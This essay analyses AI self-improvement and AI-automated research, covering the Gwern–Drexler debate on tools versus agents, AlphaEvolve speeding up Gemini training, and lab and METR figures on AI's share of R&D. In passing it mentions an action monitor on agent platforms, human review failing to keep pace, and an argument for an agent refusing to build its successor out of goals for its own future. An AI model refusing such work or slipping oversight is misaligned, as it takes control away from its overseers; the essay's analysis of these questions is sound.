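One objection is economic. If a step takes up a share p of a process and becomes k times faster, then by Amdahl's law the whole process becomes

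1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster. If people account for half the time it takes to make a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Companies therefore have a reason to remove the people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this pressure in AI research, reporting that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. But the objection concerns speed and competition. A process that waits for people can still improve, and Drexler thinks people can guide and monitor research from outside its fastest loop.

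Gwern's more fundamental objection is that learning itself benefits from action. Suppose a learner knows only that a metal melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and wants to find its melting point to within one degree. Testing temperatures at random would take about 1,000 tests. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes ten, because every test halves the range.

According to Gwern, the same principle holds throughout machine learning. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and how to design other networks. AlphaGo, for example, reached professional level by predicting human moves but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

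There is strong evidence that choosing data well helps, including Voyager's poor results with random tasks. But a few lines of code can choose well enough to find a metal's melting point. This code is an agent in the strict sense if it picks each test for what the test will reveal, though it has no goal beyond the measurement and no model of itself. It only needs to remember the highest temperature at which the metal stayed solid and the lowest at which it melted.

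Gwern and Drexler cite some of the same research, including work by Barret Zoph and colleagues that used reinforcement learning to search for better network designs. Drexler counts this as automated research that services can provide, while Gwern counts it as an AI taking actions. They therefore disagree partly about what to call such a system and partly about whether limited systems like it will give way to agents with much broader control.

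Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents can match any tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. Like Schaul's argument for making every part of a system editable, the proof concerns only the best possible behaviour, and the agent still has to learn when acting helps. Gwern grants that learning this takes enough data and a horizon long enough for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. He also says agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

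Gwern says a tool "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps" because it only makes its best guess from a fixed set of data. STaR is a partial counterexample because it improved without choosing its questions. It stopped improving when it solved no new questions, as Gwern would expect. Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, adds that even if an AI only makes plans, the best plan may use the AI itself as a resource.

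### AlphaEvolve and its own training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is close to what Drexler described. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains how it works. The system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model modifies some of the better programs. An evaluator, which the user usually supplies, scores the new versions, and the highest-scoring ones become material for further changes.

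Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, which runs on language models from Google's Gemini family, to improve a matrix-multiplication routine used in Gemini's training. The company reported that the routine became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If each generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. Faster training makes a model more capable only if developers use the time they save to train it further or to run more experiments. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, lists other uses of AlphaEvolve that could help AI development, including data-centre scheduling and circuit design.

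People set the goal in each case, which can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months refining what they asked for, because the results kept revealing constraints they hadn't thought to mention. Once the goal is set, the evaluator judges the results automatically.

AlphaEvolve needs only a routine's code and a score, not information about the routine's connection to Gemini. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the same loop to encryption software, with a programmer again supplying the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator.

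### What the laboratories report

AI companies say their models now do a large share of their research, though most of the figures are self-reported. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. At the "leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

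At the top level, the AI would find the problem, decide what work to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that no area Anthropic measured had reached this level, and that Anthropic based its measurements on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

The 26% is a share of the work and doesn't show how much faster research has become. If that work had taken 26% of the total time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast.

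People at Anthropic still choose most of the goals, but Claude may be getting better at choosing the smaller ones. Anthropic compared models' and people's choices of what to do next during research sessions, according to a summary by gentic.news. The best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic considered people better at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

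People are finding it harder to keep up with judging the results. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were working on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, but this is mainly a safety check and doesn't assess the quality of the research. An Anthropic study from October found that agents directed by its staff ran for six times as long as the staff worked. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* ("Anthropic cut junior specialists among technical staff from 27% to 9%", 2026) reports that in some teams, reading everything these agents produced could take more than half the working week.

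In early September, OpenAI also said that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). People direct the system and set the research priorities. They also had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

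Independent researchers have found that agents do worse when the question is less well defined. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers. People set the questions and judged the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the research was the weak point, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

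None of these figures measures what the models know about themselves. An agent that debugs training code for the next Claude has to understand the code and its logs. It could also learn from those logs which mistakes Claude models tend to make.

### How much faster AI makes AI research

Benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so outsiders depend on evidence from inside the companies. Some of that evidence has been thin. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it judged that its model Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

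In September 2026, Anthropic found that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. METR then examined the question with access to unreleased results, computing records and staff, and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered this share very uncertain.

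The two findings are compatible. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it raised the pace by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. At the top of METR's interval, the factor would be about 2.4, more than double. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

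Employees' estimates were much higher. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the latest model multiplied their output by about four, and in informal October polls some employees said they worked as much as 12 times as fast. Amdahl's law may explain part of the gap, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

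METR found that the models worked mainly as assistants, though it saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more. A near-doubling of pace therefore didn't require an AI that set its own goals.

A faster pace also isn't necessarily an accelerating one. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, and each model shortens the development of the next by 10%, to 10.8 months, then 9.7, and so on. However many generations followed, they would all fit into ten years, which is the mathematical form of an intelligence explosion. But if each generation also required 12% more work than the last, development times would grow slightly. The outcome depends on whether research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the research, and the calculation is the same for an agent as for a set of services.

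### Which "self" improves

When an older model helps a company train a newer one, it is unclear whether anything has improved itself. Schaul's definition of self-improvement requires a system's outputs to influence its own later learning. If the system is the older model's weights, they stay the same while a different set improves. If it is the whole line of Claude models, each model's outputs shape the next and the line improves, much as a population of bacteria does. If it is the company, the system includes people who set the goals and know whose model they are training.

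If the whole company counts as the self-improving system, then self-improvement does involve agents with self-knowledge, but this is little evidence about whether the AI needs a model of itself. The owners of a machine-tool factory also know what they are doing when they use their tools to build better ones. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 expert workshop, avoids having to draw a boundary around the system by defining AI R&D automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. It notes that some experts see such automation as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

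A swap like the one suggested for self-editing agents would be more informative. The company could give its model's research work to a rival's model of equal skill and see whether the successor is just as good. For AlphaEvolve's matrix routine, the swap would almost certainly make no difference. In more open-ended research, the company's own model might better predict which training data would help a similar model, but it might also miss weaknesses it shares with the successor, which a rival's model would detect.

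The company could also replace its people one job at a time. To choose research projects, for example, it could use a fixed rule that continues whichever project gained the most per hour of computing last month. This rule would abandon projects that take longer to show results. A planner that predicted each project's eventual effect could avoid this mistake, and it would be an agent in the strict sense. But its goal could be as limited as getting the best test score within a set budget, and it could treat the next model like any other product. Salib's reason for an agent to refuse to build the next model would apply only if the planner also had goals for its own future, which it doesn't need to choose good experiments.
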